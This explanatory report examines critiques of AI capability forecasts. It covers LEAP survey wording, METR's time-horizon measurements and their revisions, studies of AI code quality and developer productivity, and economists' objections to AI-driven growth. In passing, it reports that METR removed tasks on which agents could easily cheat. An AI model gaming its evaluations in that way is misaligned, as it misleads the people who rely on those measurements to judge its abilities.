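The institute also stood by its reasons for asking about the panel's votes. People may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about the votes, but the institute could also ask experts what they themselves expect, as titotal suggested. Karger argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. It concerned only one of 18 questions, though the institute had used that question to contrast its experts with the leaders of AI companies.

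### Asking only one version

Bouchard's original complaint, on 14 November, was about the scenarios. Even in the slowest one, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. People who saw this as the bottom of the scale might have shifted all their expectations upwards.

Benjamin Tereick replied the same day. He does not speak for the institute, and he disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to it. He pointed out that anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. He also argued that if the wording had a strong effect, the results would conflict with those from other LEAP questions that allowed very low answers, and he doubted that they did. He added that the average expert expected only 28% of panelists to choose "slow", so most respondents did not seem to find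 that scenario wildly ambitious. He agreed that the question could have been better, perhaps with an option below all three scenarios.

The 28% is weak evidence because an inflated scale would itself push answers away from the bottom option. Comparing the answers with those to other questions would be better, but Bouchard found them hard to match up. Bouchard replied that one version of a question isn't enough to measure how much its wording matters, just as a drug trial needs a control group, and cited the gap between 2047 and 2116 as proof that wording effects can be huge and unexpected.

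Bouchard's description of the slow scenario as close to human-level AI was less convincing. Murphy said some people thought the scenario had already happened, and METR estimated that December that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, which suggests that the programming part of the scenario was not far off. However, even a realistic scenario can distort answers if it is the slowest one offered. Murphy accepted that framing always has some influence, and said that LEAP was running its own tests of framing and would publish more about them.

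AI Impacts would have been less exposed to this criticism, because it routinely gives different versions of a question to random groups. It found and published its largest wording effect this way, although it still can't say which answer to believe. LEAP mostly relies on asking many questions with checkable answers. These will eventually show who was right, but they can't yet show how much the wording influenced the forecasts. The institute behind LEAP had good reason to test more wordings, since its 2023 study had produced the 750,000-fold difference.

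Both groups also repeat questions over time, as LEAP did with one from 2025 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeating a question shows how opinion has changed, and that change is easier to trust than any single date, provided the wording distorts the answers about equally each time. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' respondents moved the task date forward by 13 years and the occupation date by 48, so that both fell sooner. Their dates for full automation still differed greatly between the two wordings, but under both they had come to expect it earlier.

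## What did METR change after critics questioned its time-horizon measurements?

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues, originally titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The team collected about 170 tasks, including a new set of very short software tasks, some tasks from METR's HCAST collection, and a few machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, and it doubled about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in 2030.

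Building tasks and paying people to attempt them was expensive. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that the team had done the least work it could to establish the trend. Readers soon also used the tasks to compare each new model with the last, and the AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, considered them the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Most of the statistical objections concern whether a suite that METR built cheaply to establish a trend can support these other uses.

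### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's suite, so a few successes could change a new model's horizon a lot. Kwa did not mention the essay, but he conceded that METR now had too few tasks of two hours or more for testing future models. He wrote that the suite had been large enough at first.

Weeks later METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. The release note from METR compares the two versions:

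| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR reused its old figures for the three oldest models instead of rerunning them, so the match between the old and new trends since 2019 is weaker evidence than it looks. Progress since 2023 looked noticeably faster after the update because time-horizon estimates fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR had also switched to new testing software, but it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems and found that the software explained only a small part of the change.

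METR's explanation was that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. This means that the choice of tasks alone can shorten the recent doubling time by a fifth. The new figure of 131 days is only just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211. METR also pointed out that the interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks were in both versions.

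The extra tasks narrowed the error bars for a while. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. About three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours after a correction in early March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top was more than five times the estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

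A March 2026 analysis by Alexander Barry for METR showed that a handful of tasks could substantially change a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could in principle train on those tasks. When Barry removed them, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, which has five problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores looked legitimate, but the essay's concern about small numbers of tasks was justified either way.

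On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite, according to its change log. Estimating a 50% horizon requires both tasks that the agent usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. No task in the suite took more than 30 hours, so it had few tasks that the strongest models would usually fail.

### Guesses about human times

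Any error in the human completion times directly affects the time horizons. METR lacks usable measurements for 29% of its tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for each instead. Among tasks of eight hours or more, 26 of 31 have estimated times, compared with 8 of 14 in the old suite. TH1.1 therefore eased the shortage of long tasks but made Cunningham's objection about unmeasured times more serious.

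Kwa first answered that random errors in the times had made little difference in the team's tests. Barry then measured the errors by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. So a task that METR estimates at 12 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

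These errors make the horizons of the strongest models too high. A task can be among the longest in the suite because it really is long or because somebody overestimated it, so the longest tasks include more overestimates than underestimates. Barry estimated the size of this bias in two ways. Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by 10–15%. Barry also added artificial errors of known size, tracked how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no errors. This suggested a reduction of about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

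Leaving out failed human attempts causes an error in the opposite direction. People failed by submitting a wrong answer, giving up, or running out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re. If someone works on a task for eight hours without finishing, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR averages only the times from successful attempts. Kwa acknowledged that counting the failures would increase the estimated task lengths, but he defended leaving them out, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

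On 29 November 2026, a pseudonymous reader, ErnestScribbler, published an independent estimate of this effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. That would roughly offset Barry's 30% reduction, but both figures are too uncertain to be sure of this. Kwa's reason for ignoring failures is sensible if many of them had nothing to do with difficulty, but METR has not shown how many were unrelated to it.

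### A curve with two adjustable numbers

METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, the horizon and the slope, so an agent's results on one-minute tasks affect its estimated success on ten-hour tasks. Kwa conceded that the 80% horizon is therefore not fully independent of the 50% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, went further, arguing in its full title that the 80% horizons were "an order of magnitude off".

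The link between slope and horizon also explains the correction of March 2026. METR's software should have chosen the horizon and slope that made the observed results most likely. Instead it maximised

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits an agent's results and β is the slope. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow.

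Suppose an agent is known to succeed 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks. Using the base-2 formula, a hypothetical slope of 0.6 puts its 50% point at about 10 hours, while a slope of 0.5 puts it at nearly 14 hours. Strong agents succeed on most of the suite, so their 50% point is near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve moves it to even longer ones. For weak agents, the penalty tended to lower the horizon. The mistake therefore made growth look slightly faster than it was. Correcting it cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, or roughly two months of progress at the original rate.

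After seeing one mistake, Barry looked for other choices that might matter. In one test, he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the curve shallower. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

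Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including a survival curve that Gus Hamilton had already applied to METR's results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The 80% figures were therefore less trustworthy, as Moss had argued, though they changed by a factor of two, not ten. A simpler curve, with one slope for all agents, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

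Two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this idea in October 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, which exam designers use to work out how hard each question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simpler of their two models,

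log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and t is the human time. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never decreases as t increases. Their second model also allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty and an agent's repeated attempts at a task to resemble one another. Repeated attempts were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases, whereas a model with independent attempts predicts about 60%.

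They tested their two models by dividing the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. Both beat Barry's single-slope curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came largely from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian's main finding was that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. But this similarity in difficulty makes the time horizons of GPT-4-era models hard to estimate precisely, and the trend since 2023 starts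 with those models.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to human time, the points almost exactly matched METR's published horizons after rescaling. METR's graph therefore seems to track ability well, even where its unit of human time is misleading.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion using a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time grows. The two curves gave similar time horizons and nearly the same ranking of AI models. The paper recommended reading the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, since they depend on the people timed and the tasks chosen.

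Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, raises the more basic concern that a benchmark may reliably show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Such a benchmark can't measure how fast AI is progressing. METR tried to supply the missing scale by using the time humans take to complete tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight line outside the 2-to-30-minute range, which suggests that this partly worked for these software tasks, but they warn that the line could bend again for tasks longer than any in the suite.

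### Why the trend is steadier than the readings

ErnestScribbler tested how METR's results would change if its human times were treated as uncertain instead of exact. The recalculation allowed for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks whose human times were only estimated. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Applying an error as large as the typical spread between people to every task moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

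These results are consistent because a doubling time depends only on ratios between horizons. If every true horizon is 2.3 times the published one, the whole trend line moves up by 1.2 doublings and its slope stays the same. If the doubling time is seven months, this error shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about eight months, no matter how far ahead that date is.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones changes the slope, by an amount that depends on the period the trend covers. If METR has overestimated the length of tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor of two but judged shorter ones correctly, the model's horizon on TH1.1 would be 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 5 hours 20 minutes, and the trend would lose one doubling.

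| Starting model and its horizon | Doublings up to Opus 4.5 | Effect of removing one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2 seconds | 13.2 | Doubling time 8% longer |
| GPT-4 (first version), 3.5 minutes | 6.5 | Doubling time 18% longer |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 2.4 | Doubling time 71% longer |

Kwa's defence of the long-run slope relies on the first row. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length has little effect on the whole trend. Cunningham's objection is about the last row, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 both came out in 2025. Both are right, because the seven-month doubling time since 2019 is hard to overturn, but the evidence that progress sped up in 2025 depends heavily on tasks whose length METR mostly estimated. A twofold error is larger than Barry's central estimate of about half a doubling, but Barry could not exclude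 it.

A different bias could hide real acceleration. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, they would finish faster than average participants, and METR would underestimate the newest models' horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data only days ago, so it is too early to count the request as unanswered. Task selection is another risk. Kwa explained that METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot do but future models might manage in one or two years, and accepted that this could favour some abilities over others.

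### Longer tasks in TH2

METR published results from its next task suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). TH2 includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

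Newsroom America reports that some AI abilities were still improving exponentially on the updated plot. It says the doubling time on the original plot was four months, but METR's figure in March 2025 was about seven. Four months is closer to the doubling time since 2023 under TH1.1.

Longer tasks address the problem behind the 16-hour warning because strong models again face tasks they can fail. But adding longer tasks does not establish how long people take to complete them. Newsroom America describes the new lengths as estimates, and timing people on tasks that last days or weeks is harder and more expensive than anything METR did for the first suite. Kinniment and colleagues cover estimating difficulty and timing people in one appendix, and diagnostics for the horizons in another.

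### Whether critics prompted the changes

METR has given outside critics little explicit credit. Kwa's note begins by mentioning "various criticisms" but attributes a specific objection only to Cunningham, a colleague. Barry's analysis does acknowledge an outsider by pointing readers to Hamilton's work on the survival curve. That curve was one of many alternatives, and METR does not appear to have adopted it for its published horizons.

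METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gave a different reason for the larger suites: most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so rapidly improving models required new tasks. The timing supports this explanation. The 16-hour warning appeared on the same day as a model too strong for the suite, so it can be explained without any particular critique.

Critics may have had more influence on how METR analyses its results. Nguyen and Fithian recommended publishing diagnostic plots with any new time horizons, and they thanked Barry and METR's Jonathan Gabor for discussions. Gabor also contributed to the TH2 report, which appeared the following month with an appendix on diagnostics. METR staff therefore knew Nguyen and Fithian, but METR may have planned the appendix before those conversations.

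### Requests that METR declined

Kwa agreed that a spline would be better than METR's two-parameter curve, and recommended one to anyone with a large enough benchmark who wants to measure high success rates. He gave four reasons for not using one: the 80% horizon had been an afterthought, METR wanted a method that readers could easily understand, there were too few tasks to support many more parameters, and the calculation already required about 300,000 fits. The argument about too few tasks now looks weaker. Barry's splines, fitted separately to each agent, did not beat the simpler curve, but Nguyen and Fithian got better predictions from the same suite by sharing one spline among all agents. The gain is small for the newest models, so METR has lost little by waiting.

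METR also defends fitting an exponential trend to the horizons. It says on its time-horizon page that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth shows no sign yet of slowing, so small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The argument against the S-shaped curve is sound. But the comparison with the straight line and hyperbola relies on data from before most of the recent acceleration, and Moss's later reanalysis found that four differently shaped curves fitted equally well.

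METR's clearest refusal was to provide a 99% horizon, which would matter for work where mistakes do serious harm. Kwa estimated that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 tasks in all of TH1.1. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of the 300. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

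These are good reasons for not publishing a number. METR also says it expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon for any given slope. Unless the slopes change greatly from one model to the next, the two trends will look alike whatever happens at 99%.

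## How has METR answered the charge that its tasks are unlike real work?

METR's time horizons could be exact and still reveal little about ordinary jobs, because its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, while real work involves vague goals, other people and years of context. METR conceded much of this from the start, writing in its March 2025 announcement that AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their rapid progress corresponded to real-world impact.

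METR has since tested the gap between its tasks and real work in several ways, and most of the results support the critics. AI does much worse on realistic work than METR's headline time horizons suggest. METR has a better case that AI is also improving quickly on messier work, but it has not yet shown this for work that depends on judgement.

### What the critics objected to

In its 2025 essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. It gave three reasons. First, horizons depend heavily on the subject. A similar analysis of chess would have given the AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Second, many jobs need success rates of 95% or more, and extending METR's curve to 99% shrinks a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. Third, real tasks depend on context. To answer an email about a job, an AI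 has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. Epoch doubted that METR's researchers believed AI could do most one-hour tasks, and it accepted that they had found exponential progress on the kind of software problems found in benchmarks.

Nathan Witkin was much harsher in Transformer, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of his case came from METR's own paper, which lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, agents never work with or against other agents, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thought METR should have made that its main result.

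Witkin also argued that the human times were too long. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent 25–75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. In a separate test on problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders it had hired. A task that takes a newcomer five hours may therefore take an insider an hour or less, and an AI that can do it replaces less of an insider's time than "five hours" implies. METR defines the horizon by how long tasks take someone new to the project, but a reader who sees only the graph would not know that.

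Witkin's complaint that hourly pay rewarded slowness is weaker, because METR also gave the fastest successful person on each task a bonus equal to the hourly rate times the average time taken. On a task with an average of three hours, someone who wasted 18 minutes would earn 18 minutes' extra pay, but would lose money overall if this cut their chance of winning the bonus by more than ten percentage points, which could easily happen with about three people per task. Epoch had the opposite worry, that the pay encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to more profitable tasks.

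METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before Transformer published them. But the journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx as saying people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

In its original paper, METR had tried to measure how realism affects performance. Kwa and colleagues scored every task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself. They compared models' success rates with the rates predicted from task length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. However, success had risen at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness seemed to lower performance without slowing progress.

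Witkin's 30% figure comes from the same data. It measures how good models released up to early 2025 were, not how fast they were improving, so it does not contradict METR's trend. The test's main weakness is that it included no very messy tasks. METR's tasks averaged about 3 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend may therefore not extend to research, even though it holds for slightly messy programming problems.

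In July 2025, METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied its time-horizon method to nine benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving. It used existing results and rough estimates of how long the tasks take people, so the figures are less precise than those for METR's own suite. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly.

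This confirms Epoch's point about subjects. Epoch had used OSWorld, one of the same benchmarks, as an example. People completed about 73% of its simple computer tasks, typically in under two minutes, while the best AI at the time completed just over 40%.

METR also found that horizons in most of these fields were growing about as fast as in software, or faster, though growth in self-driving was much slower. If horizons in two fields keep growing at the same rate, even a very large gap in ability can mean a fairly short delay. A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if computer use and software both double every seven months, computer use reaches any given horizon three to four years after software.

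There is good reason to doubt that they always will. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's benchmarks also had checkable answers, so its comparison could not test this.

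Task length does not always predict difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether its models would succeed. Kwa admitted he did not know why.

### Would anyone use the code?

METR's suite counts a solution as a success if it passes automatic checks, but a software project also needs code that other people can read and maintain. In August 2025, METR compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a solution that had passed,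 about a third of the time the whole task would take.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* followed in March 2026 with a larger study. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected roughly a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this strictness. On average, the share that maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score.

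These studies are METR's most direct answer to the charge, and they largely support the critics. They probably understate what the agents could do, because a human programmer can revise rejected work and these agents could not. A few review comments could also have fixed many of the faults that the first study found in the agents' work. The second study found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than automatic scores. If that holds up, it damages METR's case more than the gap between the two measures does, because METR's main defence relies on the trend.

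### The developer trial

METR has also measured uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI than without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

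Critics objected that the trial was small, that most of the developers were new to Cursor, and that developers who know a large project well have the least to gain from an AI assistant that doesn't. METR had already listed many of these limits and warned against applying the result to most developers. It found no clear improvement over developers' first few dozen hours with Cursor, though it had little data on anyone with more experience. The objections are good reasons not to generalise, but random assignment makes the slowdown fairly convincing for these developers and these tools.

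The trial is now a historical result about tools from early 2025. METR began a larger round later that year, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026:

| Group | Time taken with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

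METR did not trust the newer numbers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR said some did this because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the tasks with the largest savings were the most likely to be missing, which would make AI look less useful than it was. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measured how much they got done. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say how much more.

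METR therefore changed the experiment's design and began looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of records of people working with coding agents. Problems within the experiment were the main reason for this change in method. By June 2026, METR had also published a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling of how far AI was automating software engineering and AI research. Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks, but they rely on self-reports, and developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

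### Data from inside AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI and Google released figures on how well agents did the work their own employees gave them. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with the horizons METR's trend predicts. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A second comparison used the best model available anywhere on 1 September, which had a predicted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times longer than Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

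The smaller gaps are fairer because they match the predictions to the models that the companies were using. But even these gaps rely on predicted horizons that METR never measured. Naam used estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's suite can reliably measure. Naam's numbers are therefore stronger evidence against extrapolating the graph than against METR's measurements.

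The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, while an AI company probably has its own staff in mind when it estimates how long a task takes. If OpenAI's staff are 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as METR's engineers were, that alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The 5 to 18 range comes from a handful of problems in one organisation's code, so this is only a rough indication of how much the choice of people could matter.

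Requiring 80% success also widens the gap. Some tasks that employees give an agent are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, and that 15% of its tasks become impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only if the tasks are much shorter.

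| | All tasks possible | 15% impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 48 minutes | 10 minutes |

The agent is no less able, but its 80% horizon is five times shorter. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Naam has since added replies to several objections, including one about impossible tasks. Unclear or impossible requests are part of real work, so the short 80% horizon reflects how often employees can rely on an agent, but it is a poor measure of the agent's ability.

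Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is a more serious challenge, because a constant difference in measured times cannot explain it. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. With a slope of 0.6, this means the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or about once every four months, which is close to METR's recent pace. A shallower slope would imply faster growth. Both findings could hold if agents are getting better at hard tasks while a fairly stable share of requests keeps failing for other reasons. Employees may also have started giving agents different work over those months, which would distort either figure.

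### Tasks that need judgement

METR found a similar divide in its own tests in 2026. In its June report, it concluded that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, as when rewriting an existing program or hunting for security flaws. They were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement or an understanding of an adversary. METR saw both tendencies when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the same month. The model solved some software tasks that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and gave priority to the wrong information.

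In November, Kinniment and colleagues included judgement-based tasks in METR's main review of AI abilities. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

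Both tasks are relevant to whether AI can automate AI research, since researchers constantly decide which experiments are worth running and which arguments are sound. Neither task uses the automatic scoring that critics had objected to. But the results depend on the raters' taste, and METR's staff may look for different things in a test than other researchers would.

Models had still improved at designing tests. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true, presumably because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use.

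The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The results so far fit his view that AI will change society gradually.

They do not yet show how quickly AI is getting better at such work. To measure a trend in judgement, METR would need comparable scores from many models over several years. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows the direction of change, but METR can't calculate a doubling time from it. Matt Putz, who worked on the November review, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

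## How has Epoch AI answered economists' objections to fast AI-driven growth?

The world economy grows by about 3% a year. Since 2023, researchers at Epoch AI have argued that AI able to do most human jobs could push this above 30%, which they call explosive growth. Many economists expect a far smaller effect. Epoch's researchers have listed the economists' objections, judged how strong each one is, and built several of them into a model called GATE. They do not endorse some of GATE's most extreme numbers but still consider explosive growth a real possibility. In 2026, Epoch published a new reason to doubt one of the ways it could happen.

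### What the economists object to

The best-known objection is that tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Suppose an economy has two tasks, writing software and installing machines, and every product needs both. A simple formula for its output is

output = [½ × a^ρ + ½ × b^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a and b are the amounts of each task and ρ (rho) sets how well more of one makes up for less of the other. When ρ is below zero the tasks are complements, and the further below zero it is, the tighter the bottleneck. The table uses ρ = −1 and starts with one unit of each task.

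| What AI does | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| 10 times as much software | 1.8 |
| 100 times as much software | 1.98 |
| Unlimited software | 2 |
| Unlimited software, and the programmers become installers | 4 |
| 100 times as much of both tasks | 100 |

Output can at most double if installation stays the same, however much software AI writes. Retraining the programmers to install machines raises the limit to four times the original output, and the limit disappears once AI can also install machines. The dispute is largely about how long the economy will stay at the stage where AI can write software but can't install machines.

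Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford expect AI to speed up economic growth only slowly over the coming decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how much automation contributed to past US growth, then used the results to project the effects of AI. In an early version of the paper, growth speeds up over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. They marked the March 2026 version as preliminary and warned that the numbers may change.

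Daron Acemoglu of MIT doubts that AI will profitably do many tasks. His 2024 estimate, later published in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), multiplied the share of tasks affected by the average saving on each. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he drew on findings that AI might affect about 20% of US job tasks and that companies could profitably automate 23% of suitable tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, so it was only a rough guide to language models even then.

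Other objections concern delay. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, governments may forbid AI in some jobs, and factories and power stations take time to build. (Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption.)

### Nine objections and their ratings

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weighed nine objections against three reasons to expect explosive growth. Both worked at Epoch.

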